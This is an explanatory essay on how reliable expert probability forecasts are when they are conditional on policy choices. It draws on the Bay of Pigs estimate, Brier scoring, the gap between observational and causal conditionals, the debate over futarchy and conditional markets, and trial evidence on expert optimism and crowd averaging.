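# How reliable are expert probabilities for outcomes conditional on policy choices

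## What a probability conditional on a policy claims

A policy-conditional forecast is a probability or other estimate for an outcome, assuming someone adopts a stated policy. An example is "If the ministry adopts plan A, the chance of success is 40%." *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny, 2022) treats such forecasts as if/then statements and suggests comparing each option with a baseline forecast for the same outcome without the policy. Intelligence analysts, government economists, tournament forecasters and surveyed specialists all produce these forecasts, and governments use them to choose between options or to decide whether to act at all.

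### The Bay of Pigs estimate

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he inherited a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara their evaluation. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" but gave no number. Fifteen years later General David Gray, who had drafted the evaluation, told a historian that the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten.

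*War and Chance* (Friedman 2019), a study of how foreign policy officials handle uncertainty, collects the ways people read the phrase "fair chance". Gray had meant it as a warning, much as a grade of C means "fair" work. McNamara recalled taking it that way too. David Shoup, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe the Chiefs had endorsed the operation. About 1,400 men landed on 17 April, and within three days Castro's forces had overrun them and captured nearly all of them.

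A number would have cleared up that misunderstanding. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) retells the story for this reason, and cites a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. But a number would not have fixed other problems. One was that "ultimate success" was vague. Elsewhere in the same evaluation, the Chiefs gave "a fair chance" to a narrower outcome, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and rally volunteers.

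Worse, the estimate was for a different plan. In February the CIA planned to land near the port of Trinidad. Kennedy thought this would make American involvement too obvious, so in mid-March the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles to the west. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Chiefs called the new plan "feasible" but thought Trinidad's prospects better. Yet McNamara, in the interview notes that make up the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of May 1961, said he had understood the Chiefs to prefer the Bay of Pigs. In the same notes, General Earle Wheeler, director of the Chiefs' staff, recalled that they had found the Bay of Pigs the least objectionable of three substitutes for Trinidad. McNamara probably mistook this for a preference over Trinidad itself.

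McNamara also recalled judging the chance of success "marginal" but wanting to go ahead anyway, partly because he thought the United States would never get another chance to overthrow Castro without using American troops. This was also a forecast, about what would happen if Kennedy called off the landing, but nobody seems to have assigned it a probability.

### Level, difference and ranking

Suppose advisers tell a ministry that plan A has a 40% chance of success and plan B has a 30% chance. They are making claims about the probability of success under each plan, the difference between the two probabilities (10 percentage points), and their ranking (A above B). They can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

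Suppose each plan has a true chance of success, meaning the share of times it would work if the ministry faced the same situation over and over. If the true chances are 20% and 10%, both levels are badly wrong, but the difference and the ranking are exactly right. With other true chances, a different combination of the levels, difference and ranking could be right.

| True chance under A | True chance under B | Levels (forecast: 40% and 30%) | Difference (forecast: 10 points) | Ranking (forecast: A above B) |
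|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | Both wrong by 20 points | Right | Right |
| 40% | 5% | A right, B wrong by 25 points | Wrong: 35 points | Right |
| 34% | 36% | Both within 6 points | Wrong: 2 points the other way | Wrong |

If both levels are exactly right, the difference and the ranking must be right too, but the reverse does not hold. If the levels are only nearly right, the ranking can still be wrong. The last row of the table shows how two small errors in opposite directions can reverse it. Errors shared by both forecasts cancel in the comparison. For example, an adviser who overrates the ministry's competence will probably overrate it under both plans. An adviser biased towards plan A is a bigger problem for the comparison, even if each figure looks reasonable.

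Which claim matters depends on the choice. If the plans cost the same and the ministry must adopt one of them, the ranking is enough. If plan A costs more, the ministry also needs the difference in probability. If success is worth 500 million, ten extra percentage points are worth 50 million, so A is not worth choosing if it costs over 50 million more than the other plan. The ministry needs the levels, and a baseline to compare them with, to decide whether either plan is better than doing nothing or how much to spend preparing for failure.

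People who receive such figures do not always understand what they mean. In *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*, Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe a report they prepared for Israel's foreign minister while the United States was mediating between Israel and Egypt. They had asked 19 analysts, academics and officials for the probability of events such as a war or an oil cut-off, first if the talks succeeded and then if they failed. On reading that failure would raise the probability of war with Syria, the ministry's director-general remarked, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman found this shocking, since a tenth of the harm of an all-out war is still a lot of harm. Ten points sounds small as a level of probability, but it is a large difference for one decision to make to the chance of a war.

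Percentages can also hide the distinction in another way. Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The median specialist thought a package of six policies would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut the risk by 42%. The two groups nearly agree on the relative reduction, but applying those cuts to each group's median probability gives a reduction of 2.5 percentage points for the specialists and about 0.4 for the superforecasters, a sixfold difference.

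Different kinds of forecasters tend to supply different parts of the claim. Intelligence analysts have often given levels in words. Kent begins *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1964 essay arguing for consistent terms, with a briefing officer who calls an airfield "almost certainly" military and then adds that it is "possible" its owners will build it into a system of bomber bases. Economists in finance ministries and budget offices usually estimate differences, such as how much more revenue a plan would raise than current law, and state an amount more often than a probability. Tournament forecasters give numerical levels for events that the organisers can later check. American intelligence agencies sponsored the collection of nearly a million such forecasts, which Friedman analyses. Researchers can ask specialists for both a level and a change in one survey, as Williams and colleagues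 did. A ministry that wants all three claims about its two plans will usually have to ask for them.

### What the number means

Nobody arrived at three in ten by counting earlier exile landings in Cuba. The figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Bets give it a definite meaning. Lanir and Kahneman's interviewers had each respondent choose between gambling on an event and gambling on a wheel of fortune with a marked winning region. If an adviser would rather bet on the event when the winning region covers 30% of the wheel, would rather bet on the wheel when it covers 50%, and does not care which at 40%, then the adviser's probability is 40%. With a policy-conditional forecast, the bet is off unless the ministry adopts the plan. (Even then "if the ministry adopts plan A" is ambiguous, since it can mean the worlds in which the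 ministry happens to choose A or the present world with A imposed on it.)

A person's subjective probabilities should also be consistent with each other. Tetlock (2015), in *Counterfactual History*, a class on forecasting, explains that an event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it. For example, Plan A cannot be more likely to succeed within one year than within five. This requirement rules out some combinations of probabilities but does not determine which of the rest is correct. In April 2011, Barack Obama's advisers gave estimates from 30% to 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan, and every estimate met the requirement. Obama reportedly said that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

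Readers also can't tell from a probability alone how much evidence supports it. Friedman compares a coin toss with an election that one has not followed. A person may say fifty-fifty about both, with high confidence about the coin and hardly any about the election. The ministry's 40% might be based on extensive evidence about similar plans or on a guess.

Some practitioners conclude that nobody should make such estimates. James Mattis, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in 2008 that it is not scientifically possible to predict the outcome of a military action accurately. Friedman replies that, taken strictly, this would rule out policy debate altogether, because nobody could say that one option is more likely to succeed than another. The reply seems right as far as it goes. An official who picks plan A over an equally expensive plan B with the same goal is already claiming that A is more likely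 to succeed, even without giving a number, though the official may not be good at judging this.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events she gives a 40% chance should happen about 40% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be no help in choosing between plans. If 35% of the ministry's plans succeed in the long run and she gives every plan a 35% chance, her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't show whether plan A is more likely to succeed than plan B.

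The Brier score grades each forecast separately. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, take the gap between the stated probability and the result, and square it. Lower is better. For the forecast of 40% on plan A:

- if the plan fails, the score is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16;
- if it succeeds, the score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.

The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose the scorer used the plain gap instead, and the forecaster really believes 40%. By reporting 40% she expects a penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. By reporting zero she expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40, which is better, so the rule pays her to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, zero would cost her 0.40 on average and the honest 40% only 0.24. A rule under which a forecaster's best expected score comes from reporting the true belief is called a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is one. (The guarantee can fail when the forecast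 itself helps to decide which plan goes ahead.)

The cost of a wrong level is easy to work out. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

If the true chance is 20% and the forecast is 40%, the expected squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The 0.04 comes from the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The other 0.16 comes from the randomness of the outcome and would remain even if the forecast were 20%.

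### The option nobody took

This scoring needs results, and a choice between policies produces very few. If the ministry adopts plan A, it will learn whether plan A succeeded, but it will never have a result to compare with the 30% for plan B. What would have happened under plan B is a counterfactual, the outcome under an option not taken. Without it, nobody can directly check the estimated difference between the plans or their ranking.

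Plan A's forecast can be checked against only one outcome. Suppose again that the true chance of success was 20%, and that one adviser had said 40% and another 20%. If the plan succeeds, which happens one time in five, the adviser who said 40% gets the better Brier score. Over many cases the accurate adviser's score is better by an average of 0.04 per forecast, but single scores vary so much that this lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 64 independent plans of the same kind, and few ministries get to run that many.

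Friedman asks whether a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance was wrong or just unlucky if it happens. The same problem arises when a hoped-for success doesn't happen, as at the Bay of Pigs. A landing with a 30% chance of success fails seven times in ten, and one with a 60% chance fails four times in ten. The defeat therefore favours the lower estimate by 7 to 4, which is slight evidence against anyone who had been more hopeful.

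Even that assumes the landing tested the Chiefs' estimate, and it probably didn't. The day before the landing, Kennedy cancelled the air strikes planned for dawn. Walter Poole's official history for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011) reports that their chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, objected to any suggestion that they had promised a strong chance of success. They had said only that the force could establish itself ashore given surprise and control of the air, and that the rest depended on popular support. They received the final version of the plan two days before the landing and never assessed it as a body. Shoup told the official inquiry that the operation would have succeeded if the planners' version had gone ahead. He may have been right, but no one can check that, or whether Trinidad was the better place to land.

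Tetlock describes counterfactuals as the imaginary control conditions of policy debates. Doctors running a drug trial can observe patients who don't get the drug, but people debating a policy have to imagine what would have happened without it, and they tend to imagine an outcome that suits them. In the early 1990s, Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed in that decade if Ronald Reagan had not been president in the 1980s. Conservatives thought it probably would, and liberals thought it probably would not. Both sides could easily imagine a world without Reagan's presidency, because they could agree that he nearly died in the 1981 shooting, but they disagreed about what would have followed. Their answers matched their politics so closely that the question could have been used in a test of political ideology.

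## Wording the question so that it asks about the policy's effect

A forecaster asked about plan A may estimate how often it succeeds in the futures where the ministry chooses it. This is an observational conditional probability, P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome and X the policy. Or the forecaster may estimate how likely plan A is to succeed if someone imposes it on the present situation and changes nothing else. This is an interventional probability, P(Y | do(X)). philh (2024), in *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, contrasts "in worlds where thing happens, does other-thing happen?" with "if I make thing happen, will other-thing happen?" A ministry choosing between plans wants the answer to the second question.

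### When a helpful policy looks harmful

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain the problem with two questions about COVID-19. How many Americans will die if the government mandates face masks, and how many will die if it doesn't? The difference between the answers reflects more than the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives can therefore still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

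Suppose an epidemic will turn out either severe or mild, with equal probability, and the bad outcome is a death toll above some threshold.

| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government mandates masks | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the bad outcome without a mandate | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of the bad outcome with a mandate | 50% | 10% |

The mandate lowers the risk by ten percentage points whichever epidemic arrives. But four fifths of the futures with a mandate are severe, and four fifths of the futures without one are mild. The observational conditionals are

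P(Y | mandate) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%,

P(Y | no mandate) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%.

Imposing a mandate doesn't change how severe the epidemic is, so the interventional probabilities keep the two kinds at even odds:

P(Y | do(mandate)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%,

P(Y | do(no mandate)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%.

A minister who subtracts the observational figures will conclude that the mandate adds 14 points of risk, when it removes ten. The forecaster's 42% and 28% are both correct answers to the observational question. Over many such epidemics, her forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and Brier scoring would not reveal a problem.

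The two kinds of probability can also differ when the choice has no effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes a hypothetical case in which electing Hillary Clinton rather than Jeb Bush does not change the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. Yet the chance of an attack is one in three in futures where Clinton wins and one in four in futures where Bush wins.

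Real forecasts are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the table behind them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price estimates the event's probability. A conditional market refunds everyone if a stated condition isn't met. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, discusses 2022 prices from a market that used points instead of money. They implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone anywhere in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. A no-fly zone could well lead to a launch, since NATO and Russian aircraft might clash, and Dynomight thinks this is probably why the prices differ. But a declaration would also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might do other dangerous things, such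 as sending in tanks. The prices don't show how much of the gap comes from the no-fly zone itself and how much from what it would reveal about the leaders.

### Rewording the question

Karger and colleagues would tell forecasters to assume that the government implements the policy immediately, with all else equal in the short run. Forecasters then don't have to work out what would have driven the government to act, because the epidemic is in its current state. Immediate implementation matters because forecasters asked in March 2020 about a mandate beginning in March 2021 would have to imagine every state the epidemic might have reached by then, estimate the mandate's effect in each, and average the estimates.

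Nobody can properly score the answer to a question worded this way. A government that imposes a mandate tomorrow will have reasons for doing so, so the result will only show what happens when a government wants a mandate. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) note in *ForecastBench-Sim* that real-world forecasting tests cannot ordinarily settle forecasts of an intervention's effect, because only one history happens. They instead use a computer strategy game, where they can copy a saved game, change one thing and continue playing.

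The instruction also works only if forecasters follow it. Someone told to assume a mandate tomorrow may still half-consciously infer that the epidemic must be severe. One possible check is to ask forecasters how severe the epidemic is on the day the mandate starts, and how severe it is on that same day without a mandate. If the two answers differ, the forecaster has returned to the observational reading.

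The estimated effect also depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is an unconditional forecast, which makes no assumption about the policy. In the mask example this is 35%, because the government has a 50% chance of imposing a mandate and the forecast averages over both possibilities. Subtracting the interventional forecast of 30% gives an effect of five points, half the true figure. When a policy has the same effect in all circumstances, this subtraction gives the effect multiplied by the chance that the government would not have adopted the policy anyway. If the government were 90% likely to mandate masks, a ten-point effect would show up as one point, and the policy would look almost useless because the baseline already included most of its effect.

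Karger and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest also asking about the outcome if the government does not implement the policy immediately. That is better, though "not immediately" still allows a mandate next month. This suits a ministry deciding whether to act now or wait, but one deciding whether to rule the policy out needs a question that assumes no policy before a stated date. In both cases, the forecaster must treat the absence of the policy as imposed, just as she would its presence. Otherwise she will reason that a government without a mandate probably faces a mild epidemic, and answer 28% instead of 40%.

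### Dealing with the decision-maker's reasons

Another approach is to tell forecasters what the decision-maker knows. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that market prices don't reflect. In the mask example, if everyone already knows that the epidemic is severe, the observational figures become 50% with a mandate and 60% without, and the gap between them is the true effect. Hanson would therefore publish the decision-maker's information or let people who have it trade. He would also announce clearly when the decision is about to be made, so that traders don't have to worry about a later decision based on information they haven't seen.

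This is sound, but governments often cannot publish what they know, and leaders may be unable to say what would change their decision. Putting the decision well before the outcome stops the outcome from causing the decision, but the decision can still reveal information that changes the forecast. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who has just bought a company with a terrible chief executive. The billionaire is rumoured to hate the executive and to want to wreck the company out of spite. Traders bet on what the share price will be in two years if the company fires the executive within a month, and if it doesn't. A firing would confirm the rumour, so traders would expect a lower price after it, even though the firing itself would help the company.

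Forecasters could instead answer separately for each situation, with one pair of questions for a severe epidemic and another for a mild one. In the table, this gives the right effect in both situations. Dynomight doesn't like the method, for the same reasons that statisticians are wary of it in observational studies. The questions have to hold fixed everything that influences both the policy and the outcome, but nothing that the policy changes. For example, if they held fixed the number of hospital admissions after the mandate, the estimate would leave out much of the benefit it was supposed to measure.

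Choosing the policy at random solves the problem. If the government tosses a coin to decide whether to impose a mandate, severe epidemics are equally common with and without one, and the observational figures become 30% and 40%. But a government that always chose this way couldn't use the forecasts to make its decisions. Dynomight describes a known compromise, in which the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and she chooses freely, with the market prices available to inform her. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she tosses a coin to choose the policy.

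She must be willing to obey the coin one time in twenty, and some decisions should never be left to chance. Dynomight's example is a NATO no-fly zone. The bets may also attract little effort, because people who can earn 4% in a savings account have little reason to tie up money correcting a market that has an even chance of refunding every bet (Manifold newsletter, 2025, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*). With the die, the chance of a refund rises to 97.5%, because a bet on what happens under a mandate stands only if the die shows 20 and the coin then picks the mandate.

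Hanson suggests randomly rejecting only about 5% of the changes that an organisation would otherwise accept, and he expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A commenter on his post asked whether the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random, and the mask example suggests that they would. If the government randomly drops 5% of its mandates and the no-mandate bets cover every future without one, the estimate without a mandate rises only from 28% to 29%, because ordinary refusals in mild epidemics far outnumber the random ones. If the bets count only after a random rejection, the estimate is 52%, against 42% when the mandate goes ahead. This ten-point difference is correct, although both estimates are higher than the interventional 40% and 30% because they describe epidemics in which the government wanted a mandate, and these are mostly severe.

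### Can conditional markets choose the policy?

Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations should use conditional markets to make decisions. He calls the government version futarchy. Voters would choose the goals, and the government would use betting markets to choose the policies that will achieve them. To choose between two plans, it would open a market on each, adopt the plan with the higher price, and refund all bets on the other. One might hope that this removes the problem of hidden reasons, since the government would choose by price alone.

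*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, June 2025) argues that prices in conditional markets don't measure a policy's effect and can even rank the options wrongly. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. There is a market on each. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the other market. Coin A is the better bet for anyone who has to choose now. But other traders may find out which kind of coin B is before trading closes. If it always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the organiser will flip it, and its contracts will pay $1. If it always lands tails, they will sell, the organiser will flip coin A instead, and everyone who bought coin B will get a refund. Since buyers of coin B expect a refund if it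 always lands tails, they will pay more than 59 cents, which can push its price above coin A's.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market with a rule that traders would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Coin B's price soon rose to about 90%. In theory it could have risen almost to 100%, since a buyer at any price below $1 would either gain or get a refund. The market still led to a good choice, because everyone knew the truth by the close and the organiser would flip coin B only if it was certain to land heads. But anyone who read the earlier price as the probability of heads would have been badly misled.

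A commenter under Dynomight's post had objected that the argument only works for bids that don't tip the decision. A trader whose own purchase puts coin B in the lead can't assume that someone else has discovered it to be a good coin. That seems right if nothing more will come out before the close. Dynomight then proposed a version in which something might. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, trading stops and the coin with the higher price gets its flip. On a 2, traders learn the truth about coin B. So it's equally likely that the close or the truth comes first. If the close comes first while coin B leads, a contract bought for *u* is worth 59 cents on average. If the truth comes first, it pays $1 with probability 0.59 and otherwise brings a refund. A buyer breaks even when

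0.5 × (0.59 − *u*) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − *u*) = 0,

which gives a *u* of about 74 cents. Traders should therefore keep coin B above coin A, and half the time the organiser will flip the worse coin. Losing one percentage point hardly matters, but coin B would also beat a coin known to land heads 70% of the time.

Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* in August 2025, accepting that both versions produce badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set prices but before the decision is made, and he advises against running markets that way. Where the decision date is uncertain, he would hold a new market just before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options. Prices would then decide between coin A, coin B and waiting, leaving no time for new information to arrive before the decision.

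Manifold's newsletter also argues that Dynomight has found a real design fault but overstated it. It compares the coin market to gerrymandering, which is a reason to draw electoral districts carefully rather than an argument against republics. The experiment needed exactly known odds, a scheduled revelation about one of the options, and a market that settled according to its own prices. The newsletter also reports a more encouraging test, in which Manifold's traders chose each move in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors and won 4–3. Its author doubts that this means much, and random moves would have won such a match half the time.

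Dynomight and Hanson disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a conditional price can differ from the policy's effect when the decision-maker will learn something after the traders have set it, and Dynomight wants more conditional markets, so long as people treat them like observational statistics. What is left is mostly a question of how often the sequence can be avoided. Hanson is probably right that a company could close a market and act within the hour. Governments seldom work like that. They commission forecasts, wait for intelligence reports, negotiate and then decide, so conditional prices gathered at the start will tend to flatter options whose faults may yet come to light. (Dynomight also offers a proof that no payment formula can remove the distortion while the market cancels bets on rejected options.)

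Because a survey has no bets to cancel, the organiser can simply ask for the interventional probability. But respondents are then not paid according to the right answer, which is why Karger and colleagues reward them for predicting another group's median answer.

### What the question has to specify

Even a forecaster who understands that the policy is imposed needs to know exactly what it is. The questions that Karger and colleagues put to forecasters in the summer of 2020 vary considerably in how precisely they describe the policy. The proposal to distribute masks specifies the number (10 billion), the type, and the assumption that everyone in the country has been sent at least ten by the end of August. The mask mandate covers all public spaces, including most pavements and public transport, but its description doesn't specify a penalty or who would enforce it. Two forecasters who agree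 about how well masks work could therefore give different answers if one assumes that people will be fined for not wearing them and the other assumes that posters will be the only reminder.

A usable question fixes at least the following:

- The policy's content and enforcement. This includes when it starts, how long it lasts, whom it covers, what happens to people who ignore it, and whether the forecaster should assume that officials carry it out competently or estimate that too.
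- The outcome, with a source that will report it. Manifold's newsletter gives the example of a market on "war with Venezuela" that counts an attack on any ship that has left Venezuela, even in international waters. Such a market could settle correctly and tell nobody about the risk of war.
- The date by which the outcome must happen. A vaccine prize may do little for deaths this year and a lot for deaths next year.
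- Responses by others. "All else equal" should apply at the moment of adoption and not afterwards. If Russia would retaliate against a no-fly zone, the retaliation is part of the policy's effect. Measures already in place matter as well. Karger and colleagues point out that a federal ban on large gatherings may do little where local bans have already made such gatherings rare.

For the mask mandate, the question might read: "Suppose a court orders the government to require masks in shops and on public transport from 1 September to 31 December, with a fine of 50 euros. The court's reasons have nothing to do with the state of the epidemic. What is the probability that the national statistics office will record more than 20,000 deaths from the disease between those dates? What is the probability if the court instead forbids any national mandate until 31 December? In both cases, assume that local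 authorities, businesses and the public react as you would expect them to." As with a coin toss, experts can infer nothing about the epidemic from the imaginary court's ruling.

When a question describes a policy in such detail, the forecasts may not apply to the policy that is adopted. The stay-at-home order in the 2020 survey lasted three weeks and allowed everyone except essential workers to leave home only for essential visits, such as to a doctor or a grocery shop. Many of the orders and recommendations that Americans lived under were much looser, so later studies of those cannot show whether the forecasts for the strict version were right. A ministry that expects parliament to amend its plan has a similar problem, and would do better to ask about the two or three versions most likely to pass than about the current draft.

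## Choosing whom to ask: the record in randomised trials

Once a ministry has worded its question well, it has to decide whom to ask. The best evidence on this comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance and compare the groups. Because the researchers carry out both options, they can check forecasts for each one and for the difference between them, whereas a ministry sees the result of only the plan it adopts. Random assignment also makes the observational and interventional probabilities equal, so it doesn't matter which one a forecaster had in mind.

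*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) cites an experiment in which Cohn and colleagues gave strangers "lost" wallets and counted how many people returned them. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13, and 66% of those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were exactly right about the $94 wallets, but they expected the return rate to be 3 points lower than for wallets with no money, and it was 27 points higher. If Cohn and colleagues had tested only the $94 wallets, much as a government tests only the policy it adopts, the economists' forecasts would have looked excellent.

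Most forecasts of trial results are amounts, such as a change in percentage points, rather than probabilities. A trial's result is itself an estimate, and its error raises every forecaster's expected squared error, much as the randomness of an outcome raises Brier scores. Suppose a reminder letter raises the take-up of a benefit by 4 percentage points, and the trial's estimate has a standard error of 3. A perfect forecast of 4 points then has an expected squared error of 9, the square of the standard error. A forecast of 8 points has an expected squared error of 25, because its own error of 4 points adds 16. Researchers who know the standard error can subtract the 9.

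### Forecasters expect too much

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers describe a study and invite people to predict its results. Projects in 2024 included attempts to reduce household water use in Andalusia and a cash payment programme in Chicago. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses the first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024. According to the platform, more than 4,700 people took part. Vivalt (2025) counts 1,482 key questions among the projects, 66 of which had results by the time of the analysis.

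Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large and which small. Vivalt advises funders and policymakers to collect forecasts but shrink the predicted effects by about half. Under this advice, if forecasters predict that a programme will raise employment by ten points, a ministry would plan on about five.

Experts were similarly optimistic about individual trials. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, describes a trial of three ways to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia, all of which had smaller effects than experts had predicted. In Jordan, housing subsidies for refugees had no effect on some of the main outcomes and harmed others. The effects were typically smaller than researchers and policy experts had forecast.

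Forecasters can remain too optimistic about a programme even after seeing direct evidence against it. In the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, members of the provincial assembly recorded telephone messages for their constituents, and researchers measured whether the calls changed people's opinions of their politicians and government. Neither the pilot nor the full trial found an effect. The researchers had asked 280 people, mostly political scientists, to forecast the results, and the average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effect. When the forecasters learned that the pilot had found nothing, only those who did not claim expertise in the subject lowered their forecasts as one would expect. The forecasters also misjudged how the programme would run. They expected about half of the households to answer the phone and about half of those to answer the politician's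 question, and both guesses were wrong by about 25 percentage points.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared predictions by 640 professional behavioural scientists in five studies with simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists did no better than the rules, and often did worse. They also overestimated how many published psychology findings would replicate. This may be one source of the optimism, since someone who trusts inflated published effects will predict inflated effects.

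Bowen's result and the finding that average forecasts are informative can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A forecaster who doubles every effect would predict 4 points for a programme that achieves 2 and 10 points for one that achieves 5. Her errors would be 2 and 5, the same size as those of someone who always predicts zero. But unlike that person, she would rank the programmes correctly, which is enough for choosing between them if they cost the same. Real forecasters are less useful than this, because Bowen found random error in their predictions as well as bias.

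### How many people to ask

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, studied random error in an online experiment. Nearly 10,000 people did a simple task under one of 18 conditions, with about 550 people in each. The conditions differed by essentially one paragraph of instructions. Some offered different rates of pay, and others tried motives such as comparison with other people. DellaVigna and Pope gave 314 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the average score in the other 15, and 208 completed the survey.

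The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and missed them by about 5% of the average score, compared with about 8% for individual experts. Over the 15 conditions, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the experts.

This may seem odd, because in some conditions most of the experts beat the average. A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a programme's true effect is 4 points, and three experts predict 3, 6 and 12. Their average is 7, which is 3 points too high, and two of the three experts are closer. But their squared errors are 1, 4 and 64, an average of 23, while the squared error of the average forecast is 9. The difference of 14 is the variance of the three forecasts. In general,

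average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts.

The squared error of the average forecast is therefore never larger than the experts' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. The two experts who did well this time may do badly on the next programme, and over many programmes hardly anyone remains more accurate than the average.

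The size of the gain depends on how much of the error is personal. If experts share an error *b* and each adds independent random error with variance *σ*², the expected squared error of an average of *n* experts is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Averaging the forecasts of five experts instead of relying on one removes 80% of the random part, and averaging ten removes 90%. DellaVigna and Pope found that averaging just five experts greatly improved accuracy. Averaging does not remove *b*, however many experts are included, so it cannot correct optimism that they all share.

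According to The Living Library, Nicholas Otis tested whether experts can identify the more effective of two policies, using 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The trials covered treatments such as psychotherapy and soft-skills training, and outcomes such as employment and COVID-19 vaccination. Individual experts' forecasts ranked the more effective policy first 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The forecasts of crowds of 30 did so 86% of the time, or 92% where the trial had found a clearer difference between the two policies. Crowds of ten were 18 points more accurate than individuals, at about 83%, so adding another twenty experts gained only about three points.

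If 30 experts each had an independent 65% chance of picking the better policy, a majority vote would pick it about 95% of the time. Otis averaged the experts' forecasts rather than counting votes, but the shortfall suggests that experts share some mistakes. Some pairs are also harder to judge than others, and the trial itself may have ranked two policies with similar effects in the wrong order.

Evans and colleagues report a weaker result from a broader collection of 104 papers. They tried several ways of combining forecasts to choose between two policies, including the mean, the median, the most optimistic forecast and the share of forecasters who preferred each policy. They report only that some of these methods beat random guessing. Otis may have found better results because the trials in that study were large. Many smaller trials cannot show which of two similar treatments is better,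 so even a perfect forecaster would often seem to have picked the wrong one. But crowds do make real mistakes about rankings. Development Impact describes a test in Sierra Leone of three incentive schemes for community health workers and their supervisors, in which the most successful scheme was not the one most people had expected to win.

### Seniority, confidence and past accuracy

A ministry looking for five or ten forecasters would probably start with well-known professors who have published on the subject. DellaVigna and Pope found no benefit from this. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer. Experts who had written a paper on the topic of a condition were no better at predicting its result. Doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. The experts had predicted that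 highly cited colleagues would be significantly more accurate and that doctoral students would be less accurate, so a ministry that asks experts whom to consult may get bad advice.

The prediction platform covers a much wider range of subjects, and expertise in a field did not improve accuracy there either. Academics as a whole were slightly more accurate than other people.

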